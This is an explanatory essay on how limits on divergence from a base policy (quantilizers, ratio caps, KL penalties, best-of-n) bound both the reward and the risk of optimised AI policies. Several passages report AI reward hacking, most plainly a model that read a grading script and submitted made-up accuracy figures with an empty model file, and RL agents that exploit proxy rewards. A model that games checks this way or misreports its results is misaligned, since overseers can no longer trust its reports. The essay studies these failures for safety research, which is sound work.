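# How divergence from a base policy bounds both reward and risk

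## Base policies, divergence, and what is being bounded

Many AI systems are first trained to imitate people. A pretrained language model learns to predict text that people wrote, and sampling from its predictions gives text with roughly the same mix of good and bad as human writing. Developers usually want better, so they train the model further to make outputs that score well on some measure more likely and the rest less likely. The distribution over outputs before this further training is called the base policy, π₀, and the distribution after it is the optimised policy, π.

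A divergence is a number that measures how far the optimised policy π has moved from the base policy π₀. It matters for safety because if the base policy almost never does some terrible thing, an optimised policy that stays close to it can't do that thing very often either. Several theorems make this exact. The same argument applies to brilliant outputs, since a limit on divergence restricts how much more likely any kind of output can become, whether people want it or fear it. The limit therefore caps both harm and gain, which raises the question of how much superhuman performance one gives up for a given level of safety.

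### Policies and events

In reinforcement learning (training by reward), a policy is a rule for choosing actions, usually with some randomness in it. For the bounds it is best to think of a policy as a probability distribution over whole outputs: a complete answer, a complete program, or everything an agent does from the start of a task to the end. (Strictly, there is one such distribution for each prompt. Hold the prompt fixed.)

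A language model produces one token, a word or a piece of a word, at a time. The probability of the whole output is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly as the output gets longer. If every token in a 1,000-token answer has probability one half, the whole answer has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. Token probabilities are usually above zero, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, but sequence probabilities can still be extremely small.

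Nearly every long output is extremely improbable, even a dull one, so the probability of one exact string tells you very little. People care about events, which are sets of outputs. An event's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its outputs. For example, "the answer is correct" is an event. A correct answer can be worded in a vast number of ways, each with negligible probability, but together they might account for half of what the model produces. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) defines events over an agent's whole history of actions and observations. One of its examples is the event that the agent's next action will probably send an email to the White House, which many different histories could lead to.

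### Why people anchor an optimiser to a base policy

Training pushes up a score called the proxy reward. This might be the result of a test suite, a count of clicks, or the output of a reward model (a second network that learned to predict which answers people prefer). The designers usually want something else, which they can't fully write down.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help to regulate a larger population of human drivers. The goal was short commutes, and the proxy was average vehicle speed, which correlates with short commutes under ordinary human driving. Training to maximise speed broke this correlation and made commutes longer than under the base policy.

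Language-model agents also exploit gaps in the checks used to score them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) includes a five-step task that ends in training and evaluating a small machine-learning model. A script checked that the report contained three accuracy figures and that a model file existed. In one run, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script, worked out that it never opened the model file, and passed every automated check by submitting made-up but plausible figures with an empty file. Across the benchmark, R1-Zero, which was trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, exploited gaps like this in 13.9% of runs. DeepSeek-V3, which had the same pretraining but then relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers), did so in 0.6%. This difference is consistent with optimisation pressure producing the exploits, but the comparison does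 not isolate that cause, because the two models differ in everything that came after pretraining and V3 is not a raw base model.

The hidden cost is harm that the proxy reward does not measure. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* treats it as an unknown, non-negative function of the output whose average under a reference distribution stays below a known bound. This setup is useful because we can apply it without specifying the hidden cost, as long as we have grounds for thinking that the base policy incurs little of it.

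*When to use quantilization* offers an intuition for why a base policy that imitates people should rarely cause the failures that a reward function misses. A teacher who writes a reward function may forget to penalise some possible failures, but should not forget the mistakes that teachers themselves often make. The failures missing from the reward should therefore be mostly ones that people rarely commit. The standard example is an agent whose only goal is to make money on the stock market. It appears in *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers (rules that sample from the best-scoring fraction of a base policy's outputs). The agent's goal ignores whether its trades crash the market, but human traders rarely crash the market, so a policy that stays close to theirs should rarely do so either.

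The intuition fails for the many harmful things that people do often, because an imitator will copy those at the human rate. Cohen and colleagues therefore assume only that the people being imitated would avoid the particular bad outcomes under discussion. They don't assume the same of a base policy that imitates those people, because an imitator can give some probability to things the people would never do.

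In practice the anchor is usually a penalty. The optimiser maximises

reward − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where KL is a divergence defined below and β sets the strength of the pull back towards the base. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason, which is that a policy maximising a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The penalty also has a cost that developers notice. According to *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026), training with no constraint often ends in incoherent text, while the KL term hinders progress whenever a good policy lies far from the reference. Practice has split. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, report that some recent methods for training reasoning models omit the penalty to allow larger shifts, and that other work finds a well-designed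 penalty improves both reasoning and stability.

A penalty on divergence is also weaker than a limit. Cohen and colleagues first used a fixed penalty per token, but had trouble tuning it because the agent found strategies whose reward outweighed the penalty. They switched to a design that prevents the policy from exceeding a set divergence. The theorems are about limits of this kind.

### Three ways to measure divergence

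Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs, x, y and z. The base policy mostly gives x, and training has shifted probability towards y and z.

| Output | π₀ | π | Ratio π/π₀ | π · ln(π/π₀) | (π − π₀)²/π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.243 | 0.10 |
| y | 0.09 | 0.30 | 3.33 | 0.361 | 0.49 |
| z | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.230 | 0.81 |
| Summary | | | largest: 10 | sum: 0.348 | sum: 1.40 |

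The ratio column shows how many times more likely each output became. A ratio cap C limits the largest entry in that column, so this π satisfies a cap of 10 and violates a cap of 9. The logarithm of the largest ratio is the max-divergence, here ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Statisticians also call it the worst-case regret (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012, *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*).

The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) takes the logarithm of each ratio and averages, weighting each output by its probability under π:

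KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)), summing over all outputs y.

Here the KL divergence is 0.348 nats. A nat is the unit of information under natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits. The divergence can be read as the average evidence each output from π gives that π, rather than π₀, produced it. Ten nats of evidence corresponds to odds of e¹⁰, about 22,000 to 1.

The KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies, and swapping them in the same table gives 0.234 nats. The version that anchors an optimiser puts π first, so the divergence is infinite if π gives positive probability to an output that has probability zero under π₀. Cohen and colleagues cite this as an advantage, because any finite KL budget D (the largest KL divergence allowed) then keeps such outputs at probability zero under π.

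The chi-squared divergence is the sum, over all outputs, of the squared change in probability divided by the base probability. Here it is 1.40. It penalizes large increases in the probability of rare outputs much more heavily than KL does.

The ratio cap bounds the worst case, while KL bounds an average. If no output became more than C times as likely, then no event did either, because an event's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its outputs. The same cap therefore covers every harm, including those nobody has thought of. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) applies this reasoning to copyright. It compares a generative model with a "safe" model that never saw a given copyrighted work, so a cap on the ratio limits how much more likely the first model is than the second to reproduce that work. Getting a similar guarantee from KL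 requires assuming that the log-ratio rarely strays far from its average, and it adds an error term for the times it does.

A change to the example shows why. Suppose π₀ gives x a probability of 0.9, y almost all of the remaining 0.1, and z one in a billion, and π moves one percentage point from x to z. This makes z ten million times as likely under π as under π₀, but the KL divergence is 0.15 nats, less than half of what it was in the table. The log-ratio on z is about 16, but it has a weight of only 1% in the average because π produces z 1% of the time.

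A ratio cap of C, however, always keeps the KL divergence at or below ln C, because the divergence is an average of log ratios and an average can't exceed its largest value.

### The running example

Suppose a developer has a base model that writes software on request. Let G be the useful event that the program does what the user needed on a problem the base model seldom solves, and let g be its probability under the base model. Let B be the harmful event that the program opens the user's systems to outsiders, with base probability b = 10⁻⁹ per task. The proxy reward comes from a test suite, which doesn't check directly for either event. G and B can overlap, since a program may solve the problem and also contain a back door.

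The developer accepts a risk limit of δ = 10⁻⁴, meaning that the optimised policy may produce B in at most one task in 10,000. These numbers are invented for convenience. Over a million tasks, the base model would produce 0.001 harmful programs on average and a policy at the limit would produce 100, so the limit is not especially strict for a product with many users. It allows B to become 100,000 times likelier than under the base model. Even so, the altered three-output example, with z in the role of B, exceeds the limit by a factor of 100 with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats.

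For any limit on divergence, the developer needs to know how likely π can make G and how likely it might make B. The developer is trying to make G more likely, so the first question is about the best π could do within the limit. Nobody is trying to make B more likely, but the test suite doesn't penalise it, and programs with back doors might happen to pass more tests. Because the developer doesn't know whether optimisation will make B more or less likely, the second question has to be about the worst π could do within the limit.

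Developers mostly can't work in these terms. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) argue that users want to specify an outcome (risk below a certain level), but the usual algorithms require a setting (a divergence limit or a penalty weight), so users must find the right setting by trial and error. Their method takes the user's risk limit and uses data from the safe policy to choose a ratio cap that meets it. The bounds make a similar conversion in theory, from δ and b to C or D, and then to what is left for G.

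### Superhuman outputs and rare outputs

"Superhuman" and "rare under the base policy" are different properties. A superhuman output is better than any human output, whereas a rare output is one to which π₀ gives low probability.

Most rare outputs are not superhuman. A language model assigns most strings of random characters a far lower probability than it assigns any great proof. Even a good output can be rare without being superhuman. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the company's history of its Go-playing program, gives a 1 in 10,000 chance for Move 37, the program's most famous move against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It gives the same figure for Move 78, which Lee himself played two games later and which helped him win that game.

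It is harder to say whether superhuman outputs must be rare under the base policy. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small models to imitate chess games from players below a certain rating. Models trained only on players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 reached a rating of about 1500 at a very low sampling temperature (a setting that concentrates probability on the likeliest next token). Players make different mistakes, and favouring the most popular move cancels out many of them. Some shift away from the base was necessary, because Zhang and colleagues prove that in their idealised setting, where the experts contribute equally, plain sampling from a perfect imitator never beats the best expert on average. But the shift was towards outputs the base already favoured. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. The models that did surpass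 everyone in their training data were still far below the best human players.

The chess result doesn't quite settle the matter even for chess, because the bounds apply to whole outputs. If a player picks a move of probability one half forty times in a row, the resulting sequence has probability around 10⁻¹². But many such sequences count as playing a whole game at that standard, and one would have to measure how likely the base model is to produce any one of them.

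Cohen and colleagues concede that anchoring to avoid radically inhuman behaviour could limit the potential of superhuman intelligence, though they still expect "decently-superhuman" performance from it. The pessimistic argument goes further. Its first step is that superhuman outputs are rare under a base policy that imitates humans, and its second is that making rare outputs likely requires a large divergence from that policy. The second step is mathematical, since making an event of base probability p nearly certain requires a divergence of about ln(1/p) nats. The first is an empirical premise about a particular model and task, and it could easily hold for proving a famous conjecture and fail for avoiding blunders at chess.

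## The quantilizer's cost bound and its optimality

A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of what the base policy would produce. With q = 1, it is the base policy. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches plain maximisation of the proxy reward over everything the base policy could produce. Jessica Taylor proved that this rule multiplies the expected hidden cost by at most 1/q, and that no other rule with the same worst-case cost achieves more proxy reward. Both results come from the ratio cap, and the proofs need only elementary algebra.

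### The rule and its treatment of ties

A q-quantilizer keeps the outputs with the highest proxy reward, up to a total base probability of q. It divides their base probabilities by q so that they sum to one, and gives every other output probability zero.

The stopping point usually falls partway through an output, or partway through a group of outputs with the same reward, so the exact definition needs a rule for partial inclusion. Let A(y) be the base probability of all outputs that score strictly higher than y, and let T(y) be the base probability of all outputs that score the same as y, including y itself. Then:

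- π(y) = π₀(y)/q if A(y) + T(y) ≤ q, so that the whole tied group fits in the top fraction;
- π(y) = 0 if A(y) ≥ q, so that better outputs have already filled it;
- π(y) = (π₀(y)/q) · (q − A(y))/T(y) otherwise.

In the last case, the tied outputs share the remaining probability in proportion to their base probabilities. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) uses this convention. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) instead orders tied outputs arbitrarily, so one may be included while another is excluded.

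Suppose a base model can write only five programs and a suite of ten tests scores them. With q = 0.1, the proportional rule gives:

| Program | Tests passed | π₀ | Part inside the top 0.1 | π | Ratio π/π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 10 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 3.33 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.84 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

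Programs 1 and 2 use 0.07 of the available 0.1. Programs 3 and 4 have a combined base probability of 0.09, but only 0.03 remains, so each keeps a third of its base probability. If an arbitrary order put program 4 ahead of program 3, program 4 would take all of the remaining 0.03 and its probability would rise to 0.30, which is 10 times its base probability, while program 3 would get nothing.

Both ways of breaking ties give the same average reward, but the proportional rule is safer when ties are large, as they often are with test suites. If 30% of the base model's programs pass every test, a 0.01-quantilizer with proportional sharing is the base model restricted to passing programs, and no program becomes more than about 3.3 times as likely. Breaking ties in an arbitrary order could make some of them 100 times as likely.

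### Why hidden cost grows by at most 1/q

In all three cases of the definition, the quantilizer keeps some part of y's base probability, between none and all of it, and divides that part by q. Therefore

π(y) ≤ π₀(y)/q for every output y,

which is a ratio cap of C = 1/q. Now let c(y) be any hidden cost that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(y) preserves the inequality, and summing over outputs gives

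E_π[c] ≤ (1/q) · E_π₀[c],

where E_π[c] is the average of c over outputs drawn from π. Like any ratio cap, this one also covers events, so π(B) ≤ b/q for a harmful event B.

The bound also follows from the fact that the base policy, in effect, already runs the quantilizer a fraction q of the time. Its output falls in the top fraction with probability q, and when it does, it has exactly the distribution of the quantilizer's output. (If outputs on the boundary are only partially included, a coin flip decides whether they count.) If the quantilizer's average cost were more than 1/q times the base policy's, those occasions alone would contribute more than the base policy's entire average cost.

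MIRI's two standard cases are a 0.1-quantilizer, whose expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer, whose expected cost is at most 100 times that of the base distribution. In the running example, where b = 10⁻⁹, the probability of a back door is at most 10⁻⁸ with q = 0.1. With q = 0.01 it is at most 10⁻⁷, or an average of 0.1 harmful programs in a million tasks. Under the developer's risk limit of δ = 10⁻⁴, q can be as low as b/δ = 10⁻⁵, which means sampling from the best 1 in 100,000 of the model's programs. The same inequality applies to the useful event G, so a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times as likely as the base distribution to solve the user's problem.

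The factor 1/q is a worst case, which the quantilizer reaches only if every harmful program is in the top fraction, perhaps because back doors help programs pass tests. If harm is unrelated to the score, its probability stays at b, and if the tests screen out harmful programs, it falls below b.

The bound is also relative to the base policy's risk, so it guarantees little when the base policy is already dangerous. If b were 0.02, the bound for q = 0.01 would be 2, which gives no constraint because a probability cannot exceed 1.

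### Why no other rule does better

Suppose the designers know only that the hidden cost is never negative and that it averages k under the base policy. For any rule π, suppose an adversary sees π and then chooses the most damaging hidden cost that meets these two conditions. The adversary can put an enormous cost on one rare output and zero on everything else while keeping the average under the base policy at k.

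So the adversary finds the output y* whose probability rose by the largest factor. Call that factor C. The adversary sets

c(y*) = k/π₀(y*), and c(y) = 0 for every other output.

Under the base policy, the average cost is π₀(y*) · k/π₀(y*) = k, as required. Under π, it is π(y*) · k/π₀(y*) = C · k. No other allowed cost function gives a higher average under π, because a ratio cap of C limits the average cost to C times its base value. The worst-case cost of any rule is therefore k times its largest ratio, so requiring a worst-case cost of at most k/q is equivalent to capping the ratio at 1/q.

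The quantilizer maximizes reward under that cap, which limits each output's probability to π₀(y)/q. It gives the highest-scoring output as much probability as the cap allows, then the next, and so on until the total reaches one. Any other allocation leaves a higher-scoring output below its limit while giving probability to a lower-scoring one, so moving some probability from the lower to the higher would increase the reward without breaking the cap.

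The three-output example used earlier to compare divergences shows how much this can matter. Training moved the probabilities of x, y and z from 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, so the largest ratio was 10, on z. If the hidden cost averages 1 under the base policy, the adversary puts a cost of 100 on z, and the optimised policy's average cost is 10. A 0.1-quantilizer that ranks z above y and y above x would give z a probability of 0.10, y 0.90 and x 0. Its largest ratio is also 10, so its worst-case average cost is also 10. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for x, y and z, the quantilizer's average reward is 1.1, compared with 0.5 for the optimised policy.

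A rule that always returns the single highest-scoring output does terribly by this standard. If that output has base probability p, its ratio is 1/p, and for long outputs 1/p is astronomically large. Where the possible actions form a continuum, such as the angles of a robot's joints, each exact action usually has base probability zero, and the worst-case cost has no limit. Carey points out that this applies even to methods that maximise a weighted sum of reward and closeness to the demonstrations, if they end by choosing one action. (It doesn't apply to the KL penalty that developers use on language models, because the policy that maximises the penalised reward is still spread over many outputs.)

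The theorem doesn't tell the designer which q to use. The quantilizer's true performance is at least its average proxy reward minus k/q, and lowering q increases both terms. Suppose the base policy's proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction q then averages 1 − q/2, so the guarantee is

1 − q/2 − k/q,

which is highest at q = √(2k), as long as k is at most 0.5. With k = 0.005 the best choice is q = 0.1, which guarantees 0.90, whereas imitating the base policy guarantees 0.495. Going further to q = 0.01 brings the guarantee back down to exactly 0.495, because the possible hidden cost has grown as fast as the reward. A designer who wants q = 0.01 to be the best choice needs k to be 0.00005. For k of 0.5 or more, the designer should simply imitate.

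The theorem assumes the designers don't know where the cost lies. Designers who know more can do better, and Taylor's "targeted-impact" variant is an attempt to do so. The theorem also treats the whole output as one choice, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

### When the proxy also misses benefits

The proof of the cost bound multiplies an inequality by c(y), which is valid only if c(y) is never negative. This means the proxy reward may omit harms but not benefits, whereas real proxies omit both. A test suite, for example, doesn't check for back doors or for readability, which human programmers often take some care over.

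Carey worked out what happens to the guarantee without this assumption. True performance is the proxy reward plus a hidden reward, which can be positive or negative. All the designers know about the hidden reward's average is that it is at least −k under the base policy. The best strategy depends on whether the hidden reward has a ceiling, a floor or neither.

With a ceiling of m on the hidden reward, quantilizing still gives the best guarantee, but the guarantee is weaker. The quantilizer's true performance is at least its average proxy reward minus

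k/q + (1/q − 1) · m.

The formula follows from measuring how far each output's hidden reward falls short of the ceiling m. This shortfall is never negative and averages at most k + m under the base policy, so the ordinary cost bound limits its average under the quantilizer to (k + m)/q. Subtracting that from m gives the formula, and setting m = 0 recovers Taylor's result. The extra term grows quickly. In the example with evenly spread rewards and k = 0.005, a ceiling of 0.05 lowers the guarantee at q = 0.1 from 0.90 to 0.45, which is worse than imitation. With that ceiling, the best q is about 0.33, which gives a guarantee of about 0.72.

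If the hidden reward instead has a floor of −m and no ceiling, the quantilizer loses its advantage. The base policy's average could depend on large hidden benefits from outputs that the quantilizer never produces, while every output in the top fraction has a hidden reward of −m. The quantilizer therefore guarantees only its average proxy reward minus m, while plain optimisation guarantees the maximum proxy reward minus m, which is at least as high. Imitation guarantees the base policy's average proxy reward minus k, so optimisation is the better choice if m is small and imitation is better if m is large. Carey states the optimality theorem for this case too strongly, as though no strategy could guarantee more than optimisation or more than imitation. The proof shows only that no strategy can guarantee more than the better of the two, which still rules out an advantage for quantilizers.

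If costs have no upper or lower bound, only exact imitation of the base policy has any guarantee. Every other policy makes some output more likely than the base policy does and another less likely. An adversary can assign an enormous harm to the first and an enormous benefit to the second, balanced so that the base policy's average cost doesn't change. The policy then incurs the harm more often and gets the benefit less often, and the adversary can make the harm and benefit as large as they like.

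These are the guarantees for the same example, with k = 0.005:

| Range of the hidden reward | Imitation | 0.1-quantilizer | Plain optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0 | 0.495 | 0.90 | none |
| At least −0.2 | 0.495 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| At least −0.8 | 0.495 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Unlimited | 0.495 | none | none |

Which row is realistic depends on the task. Hidden benefits are probably small for a program that sorts a spreadsheet. For an agent that acts in the world for months, ordinary actions may have large effects in both directions that roughly cancel out. MIRI lists this as a known problem for quantilizers, which do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Selecting on a proxy that ignores those effects may keep the harms but lose the benefits that offset them.

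The bound on the probability of a specific harmful event still holds in these cases. A 0.01-quantilizer writes a back door at most 100 times as often as the base model, whatever benefits the test suite overlooks. But the designer loses a guarantee about average performance, with harms and benefits added together.

### Three experiments with human demonstrations

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy reward that a learning algorithm could exploit. The "RR" in the tasks' names stands for "robust reward".

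| Task | True performance | Proxy reward | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car-RR | Reaching the finish in few steps | How far right the car is at each step | 901 |
| Hopper-RR | Staying up and moving forward | Average forward lean at the ankle | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball-RR | Score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Score | 380 |

The base policy was human play. Carey ranked the recorded episodes by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a neural network to copy the actions in them. Carey's description of the methods gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but the reported results are for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each. Carey compared these networks with one trained on all the episodes (imitation) and with a reinforcement learning agent trained on the proxy.

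In each task, the reinforcement learning agent scored high on proxy reward but low on true performance. The car stayed on the right-hand hill and didn't go on to the finish. The hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely and kept scoring. The quantilizers beat these agents on true performance in all three tasks.

They did less well against imitation. In Hopper-RR, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than the imitator, but larger values of q gave little improvement. In Mountain Car-RR and Video Pinball-RR, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, but the detailed results support this for imitation only in Hopper-RR.

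The theory predicts a different pattern. The quantilizer has a guarantee only in Video Pinball-RR, because that is the only one of the three in which the hidden reward has a ceiling (zero, when the player never traps the ball). It probably succeeded in Hopper-RR because people who leaned further forward also tended to hop better, so choosing demonstrations by lean also chose good ones. In Mountain Car-RR, lowering q raised the proxy reward as intended, but true performance still fell short of imitation.

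Small samples may also have hurt performance, since the best 1% of 380 pinball games is only about four games. Carey mentions two general reasons why the theorems may fail to carry over: the algorithm has only samples from the base distribution, and the trained network only approximates the quantilizer. The second is a serious problem for safety in particular, because a network that copies the top demonstrations imperfectly may do things that no demonstrator did, and the ratio for such actions has no limit. The experiments therefore show how useful it is to train on selected demonstrations, but they don't test the cost bound.

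### Best-of-n obeys the same kind of cap

Few developers use anything they would call a quantilizer, but many use best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the base policy and returns the one with the highest reward. Best-of-n has a ratio cap of n, meaning that it makes no output more than n times as likely as the base policy does.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probabilities, assuming that no two outputs have the same reward. Let F(y) be the probability that a draw from the base policy scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n draws score no higher than y with probability F(y)ⁿ, and all of them score strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. The best draw is y itself when the first of these happens and the second doesn't, so

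π(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

A difference of nth powers, aⁿ − bⁿ, equals (a − b) times the n-term sum aⁿ⁻¹ + aⁿ⁻²b + … + bⁿ⁻¹. Here a − b is F(y) − F⁻(y), which is π₀(y), and each of the n terms is at most 1, so π(y) ≤ n · π₀(y).

A shorter argument bounds the probability of a harmful event, and it also works when rewards tie. Best-of-n can only return a harmful program if at least one of the n draws was harmful. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so π(B) ≤ n · b. In the running example, best-of-10 writes a back door with probability at most 10⁻⁸ and best-of-100 with probability at most 10⁻⁷, the same limits as for the 0.1- and 0.01-quantilizers. The developer's risk limit allows n up to 100,000. The bound holds for any reward, even one designed to pick out back doors.

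True performance can still fall as n grows, even when hidden cost is limited. With evenly spread rewards, as before, and a hidden cost averaging 0.005 under the base policy, best-of-n has an average proxy reward of n/(n + 1) and a worst-case hidden cost of 0.005n. The guaranteed performance, which is the first minus the second, rises from 0.495 at n = 1 to about 0.86 at n = 13, then falls to 0.49 by n = 100.

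Actual performance can follow a similar curve. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, attribute the decline to the winner's curse. The highest-scoring of many outputs is often the one whose score is most inflated, just as the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item. They prove that under best-of-n, expected true reward changes direction at most once as n grows, so it may keep rising, rise and then fall, keep falling, or fall and then recover. Their algorithm HedgeTune can therefore search for the best n, using examples with both proxy and true rewards. Designers who have such examples know more about the hidden cost than Taylor's theorem assumes, and needn't plan for the worst case.

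Another approach is to correct the scores before choosing an output. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes the weakness of best-of-n to reward models that are accurate only on typical outputs of the base policy, and proposes lowering the scores of atypical ones.

By Taylor's theorem, a quantilizer with q = 1/n should earn at least as much proxy reward as best-of-n, since both obey a cap of n. The results of Beirami and colleagues show by how much. They measure the win rate, the chance that an output scores higher than a fresh draw from the base policy, with a tie counting as half a win. For best-of-n the win rate is at most n/(n + 1), or 0.909 for n = 10. For a 0.1-quantilizer it is 1 − q/2 = 0.95. Best-of-10 does worse because about 35% of the time none of its ten draws lands in the top tenth. (Measured by KL divergence instead of the largest ratio, best-of-n comes out ahead.)

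Quantilizing needn't require more computation than best-of-n, either. Beirami and colleagues analyse a procedure called rewind-and-repeat, which draws outputs from the base policy until one reaches a chosen score. If the base policy reaches that score with probability q, the procedure is exactly a q-quantilizer and takes 1/q draws on average. A 0.01-quantilizer therefore needs 100 draws on average, the same number that best-of-100 always uses.

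Developers may be running quantilizers of this kind without knowing what q is. Generating programs until one passes every test is quantilizing with q equal to the base model's pass rate. If the model passes only once in ten million attempts, 1/q is ten million, and the bound on the back-door probability is 10⁻², 100 times the developer's risk limit. Stopping after 100,000 draws would bring the bound back down to the limit, by the union bound, but the procedure would then find a passing program only about 1% of the time.

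These cases follow a general rule. Suppose a procedure draws outputs from the base policy, decides when to stop without looking ahead, and returns one of its draws. The average number of harmful draws is b times the average number of draws, so the chance of returning a harmful one can't exceed that. The ratio cap is therefore the average number of draws, which is n for best-of-n, 1/q for rewind-and-repeat, and μ + 1 for best-of-Poisson, a variant by Khalaf and colleagues that takes one draw plus a random number of further draws averaging μ. For example, a developer limited to 1,000 draws per task can't make any harm more than 1,000 times as likely by selecting among them.

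Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit. After each update the model samples from its new policy, and the next update starts from there, so modest increases in an output's probability can multiply until it is millions of times as likely as under the base policy. Capping this increase requires a separate constraint.

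## The KL price of reaching rare outputs

In reinforcement learning, developers usually constrain the KL divergence from the base policy. Because KL is an average, it isn't obvious what a given number of nats permits. A short formula gives the fewest nats needed to raise an event from one probability to another, such as to make a rare, useful output common. It can also be solved for the highest probability a harmful event can reach within a given KL limit.

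### The cheapest way to raise an event's probability

Take any event, such as "the program solves the problem", and let p be its probability under the base policy and a its probability under the optimised policy. Suppose an observer learns only whether the event occurred. To this observer each policy is a biased coin, and the KL divergence between the two coins is

kl(a, p) = a · ln(a/p) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

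By the data-processing inequality, throwing away information can't make two distributions easier to tell apart, so the full divergence is at least as large as the divergence between the coins:

KL(π‖π₀) ≥ kl(a, p).

Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, build a whole family of bounds on this step. For a single event it is easy to check directly. Splitting the sum that defines KL into outputs inside the event and outputs outside it gives

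KL(π‖π₀) = kl(a, p) + a · K_in + (1 − a) · K_out,

where K_in is the KL divergence between the two policies when both are restricted to outputs inside the event, and K_out is the same for outputs outside it. Neither can be negative, so dropping them leaves the inequality.

In the earlier three-output example, training raised the probability of z from 0.01 to 0.10. The formula gives a minimum divergence of 0.144 nats for this increase, but the policy's actual divergence was 0.348 nats. The other 0.204 nats came from K_out, because training also shifted probability from x to y.

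A simpler bound is often good enough. The terms a · ln a + (1 − a) · ln(1 − a) never add up to less than −ln 2, which they reach at a = 0.5, and the term containing 1 − p is never negative. Therefore

KL(π‖π₀) ≥ a · ln(1/p) − ln 2.

The split also shows that, for a given a, the KL divergence is smallest when K_in and K_out are both zero. The policy that achieves this multiplies the probability of every output inside the event by a/p and of every output outside it by (1 − a)/(1 − p), which keeps the proportions within each group the same. This is a special case of a result in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), which covers the average of any quantity, not just the probability of an event.

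When a = 1, the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the base policy is the base policy conditioned on the event, and its divergence is exactly ln(1/p) nats. *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011), a paper about storing the uncertain output of text-recognition software, proves this for sets of strings. If you generate programs from the base policy until one passes every test, that program is a sample from the conditioned policy, so no other method that always passes has a smaller KL divergence.

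This table gives the minimum cost in nats:

| Base probability p | To reach a = 0.01 | To reach a = 0.5 | To reach a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.014 | 2.76 | 6.91 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.082 | 6.21 | 13.82 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.15 | 9.67 | 20.72 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.22 | 13.12 | 27.63 |

If an event is a thousand times rarer under the base policy, making it certain requires only 6.9 more nats of KL divergence. Raising its probability to one half requires less than half the divergence that certainty does. If the constraint is instead a cap on the ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the base policy's, the two targets require nearly the same cap on a log scale. Raising an event from 10⁻⁹ to one half requires a cap of at least 500 million, whose natural logarithm is 20.03, compared with 20.72 for certainty.

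*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same bound to mathematics problems that a model solves only once in N attempts. If p is 1/N, raising the success rate to 90% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.37 nats for N = 2 and 2.18 nats for N = 16. It argues that training on successes found only after many attempts therefore forces larger and less stable updates.

In practice, training can produce a larger KL divergence from the base policy than the minimum needed. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) uses a toy task in which a network is shown a handwritten digit and may name any digit of the same parity. Suppose the base network gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, and the image shows an even digit. Spreading the answers equally over the five even digits gives a KL divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Always answering "4" is just as accurate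 but gives a divergence of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. The extra 1.61 nats is K_in.

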